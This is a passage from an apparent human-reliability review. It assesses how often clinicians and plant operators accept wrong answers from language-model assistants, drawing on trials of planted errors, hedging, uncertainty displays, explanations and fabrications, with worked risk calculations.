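*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested advice that falls between a fixed recommendation and a free-text answer. Residents read breast images alongside risk estimates written by ChatGPT, which they had not asked for and could not question. Some of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right management for 84.0% of cases with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Diagnostic accuracy also dropped, and the early-stage residents accounted for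 that drop.

### What changes when the operator asks

A pump alarm sounds whether or not anyone is thinking about the pump, but an operator has to decide to ask an assistant a question and choose what to include in it. The quality of the assistant's input therefore depends partly on the operator.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how language models handle incomplete questions. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response to the second version is to ask which chief. Given the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions.

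Per 100 complete questions, the models answered about 60 correctly and 39 wrongly. Per 100 incomplete ones, they answered about 32 correctly and 35 wrongly, and asked for clarification or declined to answer on the rest. Requests for clarification mostly replaced correct answers, and the number of wrong answers barely changed. The researchers ran the models with little or no extended reasoning and told them to be concise, so the models might ask more often under a more careful configuration.

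Newer commercial models do not reliably ask for clarification before acting. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle in which a person sees the target pattern and tells an AI worker, in words, which of 24 similar pieces to place. The worker can ask before placing a piece. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. When prompted to report their uncertainty, the models reported more of it for vague instructions. Look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely affected the reported uncertainty. Plants also have many look-alikes, such as the same valve on generator A and generator B.

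The crew in the masked tube rupture would not know that their question lacked the radiation reading. Unlike a question that refers to "this chief", theirs would have no visible gap, so it would be less likely to prompt a model to request more information.

How cautious a model's answer is can also depend on the purpose of the question. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models the same statistics, which were too weak to establish a cause. The models pointed out the limits of the evidence in 92–100% of answers when asked to examine it as an academic would, but in 7–18% when asked for practical advice. A follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71–100% of cases. The six scenarios concerned companies adopting generative AI, so the result may not carry over to plant faults. If it does, a crew that asks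 "what should we do?" will get a less guarded answer than one that asks what the readings support.

### Many claims, silence and the missing threshold

An alarm is right or wrong as a whole. An assistant's answer to the tube-rupture question might name the event, the generator, the procedure and five valves, eight claims in all. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right 0.98<sup>8</sup> = 85% of the time. About one answer in seven contains a mistake, usually among seven true statements that match what the crew can see on the panels. In practice the errors would cluster, because a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong valves. An analyst needs to know how much they cluster, which a single accuracy score does not measure.

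Omissions are even harder to evaluate. When detection software leaves a mammogram unmarked, the lack of a mark has a defined meaning, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong. When an assistant's answer doesn't mention the steam line to the turbine-driven pump, the omission has no defined meaning, because nobody specified which items the answer had to cover. The answer looks complete to the operator whether or not it mentions the steam line.

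Developers can try to build a threshold from the model's own uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues tested two measures of this uncertainty with GPT-4.1, which placed the right piece 53% of the time. The probability the model assigned to its chosen piece as it wrote averaged 0.97, which is useless as a warning. When the model was prompted separately to divide probability among all the pieces, the average was 0.55, much closer to its actual accuracy. This second score still separated right from wrong placements poorly, at 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

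Poelitz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the three models hedged whenever their reported uncertainty was above its median. The rule would flag 57–68% of wrong placements and 41–48% of right ones. These are hit and false-alarm rates, so the pump's formula applies. Even the highest hit rate paired with the lowest false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 4 for the pump. A developer can move the threshold, but no setting gives both a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

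### Time to check

An operator can check a vibration alarm against another instrument, but checking a free-text answer with eight claims takes longer. Suppose a crew needs six minutes to diagnose an event unaided, 90 seconds to ask the assistant and read the reply, and 40 seconds to confirm each claim. Confirming all eight takes 5 minutes 20 seconds, for a total of nearly seven minutes, so the crew saves time only if it leaves some claims unchecked.

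These numbers are invented, and good measurements are scarce. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) timed 192 people answering medical questions while they could see a language model's answer. The time taken did not differ significantly between ways of displaying the model's uncertainty, but no group worked without the assistant, so the study can't show how having the assistant affected the time taken.

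How people read may matter as much as how long they take. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77 people used an assistant with planted misinformation. Those who relied on it least read the task carefully and moved through the text in small steps. Those who relied on it most skipped the careful reading of the task and often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted the misinformation even after hesitating over it. HRA analysts could collect similar log data in a simulator.

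The table sets out what an analyst can usually find out about each kind of input.

| What the analyst asks | Alarm | Fixed recommendation | Missing for free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts it? | A measurement crossing a set value | A new case, such as a scan | How often operators will ask, when, and in what words |
| What can it output? | On or off | One item from a short list | Any complete list of possible answers |
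| How often is it wrong? | Hit and false-alarm rates from tests | Error rates from cases with known answers | Error rates for questions that nobody has tested |
| Which part is wrong? | The whole signal | Usually the whole recommendation | Error rates for each claim, and how errors cluster |
| What does silence mean? | Reading below the threshold, with a known miss rate | No finding, with a known miss rate | A list of what the answer had to include |
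| Can a designer trade misses for false alarms? | Yes, by moving the threshold | Often, by moving a cut-off | A score that separates right from wrong answers well |
| How long does checking take? | Measurable in a simulator | Measurable against unaided reading | Timings against the same task done unaided |

Several of these gaps would shrink if a plant limited its assistant to a fixed set of questions with a standard form of reply. But the assistant's answers would then be close to fixed recommendations, and the plant would lose much of the benefit of having an assistant.

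### Confident wording

A free-text answer has no alarm threshold, so an operator may look for a warning in its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Most of the wrong answers were plain statements, and only 2% used emphatic words like "definitely". As an alarm for wrong answers, hedging has a d′ of about 0.5. Sadi and colleagues found that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40% of unhedged ones, so the absence of a hedge is a poor reason to trust an answer.

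People still respond strongly to words that express confidence or doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants hard trivia questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up, and they relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time. They never saw the answers themselves, so they could judge the replies only by their wording.

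The researchers then multiplied the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate the risk of people relying on a wrong answer. When they prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty in English, 11% of its strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong, and people relied on 66% of strongly worded English openings, which gives a risk of about 7.5%. The risk in Japanese was 11.7%. The model hedged much more in Japanese, but the same participants gave less weight to Japanese hedges than to English ones, so a phrase that works in one country's control rooms may fail in another's.

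The product mixes trivia with exam questions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact percentages have little value for a current system. Rathi and colleagues' finding on plain statements is more useful. They report that people rely even more on answers with no confidence words than on emphatic ones. Most model errors also come in plain statements, so training an assistant to stop saying "definitely" would do little.

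### Whether "I'm not sure" helps

The best recent test of hedging is the human half of the puzzle study. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which the AI worker had placed a piece and reported back. Participants judged from the helper's side, usually without seeing the board, and said whether they would accept the placement. Each person saw one version of the messages:

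| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus a hedge on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus a hedge wherever the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

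With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all. When the messages described the piece, acceptance of wrong placements fell by 21 points and acceptance of right ones did not fall, although the messages sounded just as confident as before. People could compare the description with what they had asked for. In a control room, the equivalent would be an assistant that names the equipment in full ("main steam isolation valve, generator B") instead of repeating the operator's "the isolation valve".

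Hedges helped much more, but only when the researchers decided where to put them, using their knowledge of which placements were wrong. An assistant in a plant does not have that knowledge. When the model's reported uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people rejected many more right placements and accepted more wrong ones than they did with the researchers' hedges. On the turns in this experiment, that uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, and bad choices had no consequences.

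An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the phrase "I'm not sure", and later papers summarise its results differently. According to Poelitz and colleagues, hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues report that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers and that an impersonal version worked less well. Both report lower acceptance, but a safety case depends on whether acceptance falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. The puzzle results suggest that this depends on where the hedge goes.

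Displaying uncertainty as a number or colour has not solved the problem either. Villavicencio and colleagues gave people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and three others also saw the model's uncertainty, either for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. The first group accepted about half of the wrong answers. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%.

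Colouring individual words by uncertainty raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing uncertainty step by step cut the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%. People may have used the uncertainty display in place of outside checking, as Villavicencio and colleagues also suggest. That would be reasonable if the uncertainty scores were reliable, but they came from a model that is often confident when wrong.

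None of these experiments on wording included licensed operators, who know their plant and might notice a confidently worded error that a non-expert would miss. However, the radiologists in the Dratsch study also knew their subject, and wrong suggestions still led them into errors.

### Which problems are new

Before language-model assistants existed, people already followed wrong advice from automated aids and looked less carefully where an aid had marked nothing. The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong advice that was just a single category on a screen, so the effect does not require fluent prose. Whether fluent prose makes it larger remains an open question. Based on this older work, analysts can expect experience to protect people partially and unevenly.

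The evidence on benefits differs between fixed and open-ended help. Sánchez found that AI improved clinicians' performance in randomised trials of detection tasks, such as finding cancers on mammograms. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was a single trial on written cases, but it suggests that people using an accurate model may not be as accurate as the model itself.

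HRA has not previously had to deal with operators helping to produce the advice they receive. If the crew misreads the event with probability 0.04, and the vibration alarm from the start of this section independently fails to correct them with probability 0.05, both failures happen with probability 0.002. An assistant that replaces the alarm might also be wrong 5% of the time on well-posed questions. But a crew that has misread the event will describe it in terms of the misreading, and if that makes the assistant wrong half the time, the probability of both failures is 0.02. Analysts already adjust for dependency between successive human failures, and they would need to do the same for the crew's error and the assistant's.

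## How often do clinicians accept an assistant's wrong answer?

Medicine has the most controlled evidence on this question. Researchers have randomly assigned trained medical professionals to receive free-text advice that either contained mistakes or was sound. A reliability analyst needs to know both how often the assistant is wrong and how often clinicians accept its wrong answers, but hardly any study measures both. Researchers who plant errors choose the error rate and measure only how people respond. When clinicians use an assistant on real patients, the errors come from the model, and somebody has to find them afterwards.

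### Planted errors in Pakistan

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used a format that later trials have largely kept. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written patient cases. Half could use GPT-4, and half had only their usual reference works and search engines. The researchers did not alter GPT-4's answers. As the previous section noted, GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it. Doctors with access scored slightly higher than those without, with a 95% interval for the difference of −4 to 8 points. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials in which doctors did gain from GPT-4 on patient-care tasks and from AI advice given as a first or second opinion, but doctors with the model still did not reliably beat the model alone.

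Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, kept the six vignettes but added errors to some of the advice. Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan took part. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendation for each case. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the errors were clinically significant and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

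*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gives the preregistered scoring plan. For each case, the doctor names three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picks the most likely, and proposes up to three next steps. Reviewers who don't know which group the doctor is in mark each item, and the score is the total as a percentage.

| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
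|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Both rows are averages that include cases in which the advice was fine, so neither is an acceptance rate.

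A rough estimate of the rate requires some assumptions. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases without it, the 14.4-point gap in top diagnoses comes entirely from the three flawed cases, where it would be about 29 points. If the 30% of doctors who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the gap among the rest was about 41 points (29 divided by 0.7). The same steps from the adjusted difference give 37 and 52 points. Wrong advice therefore prevented a correct diagnosis in roughly three to five of every ten flawed cases, depending on which assumptions hold.

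Even that range combines two kinds of loss. Some doctors gave up a correct diagnosis because of the assistant, while others would have missed the diagnosis on their own but reached it with sound advice. The trial cannot separate the two because both trial groups had access to ChatGPT-4o. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on how often doctors gave up a correct diagnosis. Calculating relative self-reliance would require recording each doctor's diagnosis before they saw any advice.

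The intervals also look narrow for 22 doctors a side. The reported margin on the reasoning score is close to the 6 or so points expected if all 264 possible case scores were independent observations. But one doctor's six scores tend to resemble each other, which should normally widen the margin. The protocol, also titled *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 doctors enrolled, so a few may have dropped out before the analysis. A bigger limit is that the study had only three flawed cases. An interval calculated from them estimates how other doctors might respond to those errors, but is little guide to how they would respond to other kinds.

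The result is still hard to dismiss, because the loss was large even though these doctors were free to ignore the advice and had just spent 20 hours learning, among other things, to evaluate the output critically. It is unknown whether untrained doctors would have lost more, since everyone in the trial had the training.

### A nudge

A second trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. The 72 doctors in the trial diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The doctors needed at least 10 hours of training with a language model to qualify, according to Decentrialz's copy of the trial registration.

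Both groups faced the planted errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the treatment group also saw a two-part nudge, a change in presentation that leaves the choice with the doctor. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that doctors would start with a realistic expectation. The second part showed, for each case, a number for the recommendation's likely accuracy and a traffic-light colour. The number and colour came from the average of three language models from different families.

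Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain can't be compared with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial to estimate how much of the damage the nudge repairs. The doctors and the version of ChatGPT were different, and no group in this trial received only sound advice, so the size of the damage here is unknown. The overall score also doesn't show whether doctors rejected more wrong recommendations or accepted more right ones because of a reassuring colour. Since everyone in the treatment group received both parts of the nudge, the benchmark figure could have contributed nothing.

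The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to catch. Researchers wrote them into the advice, so they differ from what ChatGPT would have produced, and three other models that get the case right will tend to rate them poorly. A model's own errors may be harder to catch, because models train on much the same text and may make the same mistakes. All three raters could then give a wrong diagnosis a good colour. The trial shows that the nudge helps with errors the raters detect, but a hospital would also need to know how often they detect errors a model makes on its own.

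### Real patients in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an assistant during ordinary consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, all in one private network, Penda Health. Patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients (a cluster-randomised design), assigning 52 to a record system with the assistant and 51 to the same system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

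The assistant, built on GPT-4o, processed what the officer typed into the patient's record and returned advice without the officer having to ask. The advice came with a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. Nobody deliberately introduced errors, and officers could accept, change or disregard the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned escalation of care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the assistant, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the groups were unevenly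 spread across clinics, one of which supplied 585 control patients and 90 with the assistant. The interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and they warn that it could not rule out rare harms.

Officers with the assistant wrote better notes. In 2,000 records that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) with the assistant as without it. The interface let officers copy parts of the advice into the record, so some of that improvement may come from the assistant's wording rather than the officers' reasoning.

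For a reliability analyst, the most useful part is a review of 1,000 outputs that carried a red alert. A panel of experienced family physicians rated the advice, and the researchers recorded what the officers did with it:

| Question | Result for 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
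| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partially 573, not at all 232 |
| Did the panel think the officer's decision justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The 716 unjustified decisions were counted across all the decisions, including those in which the officer followed the advice, so they don't give the share of departures that the panel criticised. Officers departed from the advice, wholly or in part, 805 times and followed it fully 195 times. The panel therefore judged between 65% and 89% of the departures unjustified. The low figure assumes that it disapproved of all 195 decisions that followed the advice fully, which leaves 521 unjustified departures. The high figure assumes that it approved of all 195, so all 716 were departures.

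The totals provide much less evidence about the wrong answers, because only 42 outputs were unsafe or inappropriate. If officers fully followed those as often as the rest, they followed about eight, and an estimate based on eight out of 42 would have an interval from about 10% to 33%. The review also starts from red alerts, so it omits every consultation in which the assistant should have raised one but didn't.

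### When clinicians ignore good advice

In the Kenyan review, the panel rated 918 outputs safe and appropriate and 42 unsafe. If officers treated both kinds alike, as assumed above, they disregarded about 213 of the safe outputs and fully followed about eight of the unsafe ones. Following an unsafe output would then have to be about 26 times as harmful as ignoring a safe one for the total harm from each to be equal. If partly following unsafe advice does as much harm as fully following it, the factor falls to about seven.

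The assumption favors the assistant, because officers presumably spotted some of the unsafe advice. An officer may also know something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient cannot afford the test. Patients in the two groups had similar outcomes over the next two weeks, so many of the ignored alerts may not have mattered much.

The same trade-off carries over to a control room. Take the crew from the first section, which misdiagnoses a tube rupture with probability 0.04, and give it an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the crew. Borrow two rates from the clinicians: the crew ignores good advice 23% of the time, and wrong advice costs it a correct diagnosis 29% of the time. The failures are:

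- The crew is wrong, the assistant is right and the crew ignores it: 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.23 = 0.009.
- The crew is right, the assistant is wrong and the crew follows it: 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.014.
- Both are wrong: 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002.

The total is 0.025, compared with 0.04 for the crew alone. Under-use and over-use contribute amounts of the same order, so training crews to distrust the assistant could easily add as much to the total through under-use as it removes through over-use. Clinicians' rates may not hold for operators, and the assumption of independence would fail if the crew misled the assistant.

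The doctors in Goh's trial scored far below GPT-4 alone, so they may also have under-used a good assistant. But they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt used for GPT-4 alone, so some doctors may never have seen the better answers.

### Fabrications in a cardiology trial

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) counted errors that a model made on its own. The system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), is an experimental medical assistant that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, with web search and a step in which the model criticises its own draft. Nine general cardiologists at Stanford assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. The cardiologist with AMIE saw its written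 assessment and could ask it questions in a chat window. Both cardiologists had the original scans and traces, but AMIE had only the text reports.

Blinded subspecialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones (P = 0.033). Important content was missing from 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones.

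After each assisted case, the cardiologist also reported whether AMIE had fabricated anything. In seven of 107 cases (6.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 13%), the cardiologist reported a fabrication that was likely to be clinically significant. One response described excess muscle strands in the left ventricle that no imaging report mentioned. Others assumed the patient's sex or confused measurements of the aorta at rest with those during exercise. The cardiologists' comments also listed diagnoses they disagreed with, so not every item is strictly a fabrication.

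O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identified most of the fabrications, but the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists themselves. It excludes any fabrication a cardiologist believed, so it is a minimum for how often AMIE fabricated and does not measure how often cardiologists believed a fabrication. The blinded subspecialists provide a partial check. They found no significant difference in erroneous extra content between the assisted and unassisted assessments, but they judged only the finished assessments, not AMIE's own text.

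When the cardiologist asked about the muscle strands, AMIE withdrew the claim in its next reply. This is encouraging, but it would be more informative alongside a test of whether the same question makes AMIE withdraw a correct finding.

Omissions also caused problems, in one case because AMIE wasn't given the dates of a patient's tests. Two scans gave different values for how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and AMIE attributed the difference to an error in one of them. Both values were correct, because the patient had received treatment between the scans. The cardiologist found the explanation in the chart.

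### Acceptance in everyday practice

Clinic records often show how often clinicians accept an assistant's advice, but rarely whether that advice was wrong. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. Because the clinicians saw the list before choosing, a high rate could mean that the AI was good or that they deferred to it, so the review treats the figures as measures of agreement, not accuracy.

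Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists copied from a chatbot in a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The chatbot interviewed patients before the consultation and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. The researchers tested whether software could distinguish the notes of specialists who had received the report from the notes of those who hadn't. The software did barely better than chance, which the researchers take as strong evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

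That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%; the rest had no note to compare. If the chatbot usually reaches the diagnosis the specialist would have reached alone, copying it would usually not change the notes. Wrong reports are the ones that matter here, but they would be too rare to change the overall pattern.

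### Why planted and natural errors give different rates

In the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases seen by one group contained an error. In the Kenyan review, 4.2% of red-alert outputs were unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians probably respond differently at the two rates. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation in the first three will read the fourth with suspicion, but may stop reading closely after 200 good ones in a row. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns about this loss of vigilance when AI systems rarely err. If so, experiments with many planted errors understate how often clinicians would accept a rare one.

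Other differences have the opposite effect. A vignette has no patient who can contradict the advice, and a wrong answer harms nobody. It also gives the doctor all the case information at the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reported a sign of overreliance when suggestions arrived while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. The comparison on time is mixed. Doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes a case, close to the median of 11 minutes in the Kenyan clinics, but the Chinese specialists had three or four.

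Newer models have replaced every model in these trials, which affects the estimates unevenly:

| Estimate | Effect of the setting | Evidence behind it | Effect of a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues: a loss of roughly 30 to 50 points on flawed cases | Written cases and frequent errors, with opposite effects on acceptance | 22 doctors with flawed advice, three flawed cases | Small on the errors, which researchers wrote, but doctors may trust a better model more |
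| Nudge trial: a gain of 7.6 points | Planted errors are probably easier for the rating models to detect | 72 doctors, three flawed cases | Better raters, but subtler errors left to detect |
| Agweyu and colleagues: 4.2% of red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate | Real patients, but only consultations that triggered a red alert | 42 outputs | Probably a lower rate |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues: 6.5% of responses with significant fabrications | Real records, no patient present, and only the fabrications that cardiologists noticed | Seven responses | Probably a lower rate, with an unknown share still unnoticed |

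The breast-imaging residents from the previous section also saw errors far more often than they would with a working tool, because ChatGPT's risk estimates were deliberately wrong in half of the readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an interval of 6.9 to 26.5 points for their loss on management decisions.

An analyst can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them. If 4.2% of an assistant's answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs a correct diagnosis 29% of the time, the assistant adds a failure in about 1.2% of cases. Both inputs are shaky, and natural errors may cluster in hard cases, where clinicians are least able to catch them. The product does explain why ordinary trials seldom detect this kind of harm. With about 90% of diagnoses correct, the usual rule for 80% power gives the number of cases needed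 in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.012^2} = 10{,}000$$

Here p is the share of correct diagnoses and d is the difference to detect. Goh's trial had about 120 cases in each group and the Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients. Randomising by clinician increases the required sample size further. Researchers can measure how clinicians respond to wrong answers with far fewer cases by planting errors in a simulator, but they also need to measure how often the real assistant errs.

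## Do explanations, citations and visible reasoning help people catch wrong answers?

Clinicians and operators who doubt an assistant's answer need something to judge it by, so designers often have the assistant explain why the answer is right, cite the passages it retrieved, or display a reasoning trace. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that many recent models generate before they answer. After a steam generator tube rupture, for example, an assistant might point to the rising level in generator B, quote the isolation procedure, and show how it ruled out other causes.

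Explanations and citations could help operators reject a wrong answer if they spot a false reason or a passage that does not support the claim. But people may also treat the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is right, and a language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

### What checking costs

Explanations can save effort only if checking them is easier than working out the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, trace this argument to two earlier papers. Fok and Weld (2024) argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

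If an assistant names a valve and cites a page of the manual, a technician could read that page in 20 seconds, while finding it might have taken ten minutes. Checking a diagnosis is harder, because the crew has to go through the symptoms one by one to confirm that, say, a steam line break explains them all, and that is most of the work of diagnosing the event.

A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let w be the probability that the answer is wrong, h the chance that a check catches a wrong answer, L the loss from acting on one, and c the cost of the check, with L and c both in minutes. Checking is worth the effort when:

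$$w \times h \times L > c$$

With invented values of 5% for the error rate w, 70% for h and an hour for L, a reader should spend up to 0.05 × 0.7 × 60 = 2.1 minutes on a check. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.5%, that falls to about 13 seconds, so a sensible reader checks a better assistant less. In a control room, L is so large that checking is nearly always worthwhile by this calculation. But the check takes up the operator's time immediately, and those minutes count towards the probability of acting too late, while the loss is rare and comes afterwards.

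An easy check is still nearly useless if h is close to zero, which happens when the reasons given for wrong answers look as good as the reasons given for right ones.

### Explanations

*AI Consilium* summarises a 2023 vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors reviewed diagnoses along with a language model's explanations. The explanations made the doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

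*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. The study gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct.

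| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that had links.

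Whether explanations or sources help more depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If these rates held for an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, people would be right in 75% of cases with explanations, 71% with sources and 65% with bare answers. Sources would lead to higher accuracy than explanations only if more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. A designer who measured overall accuracy would therefore choose explanations for a good assistant, but more people would then follow its remaining errors. This makes explanations a poor choice if those errors include isolating a healthy steam generator.

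People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. The contradictions occurred by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the lower reliance.

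In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

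The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above the group with the bare diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
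|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help radiologists only when compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They also agreed with correct diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right. One would expect this if they judged the conclusion and skimmed the reasons.

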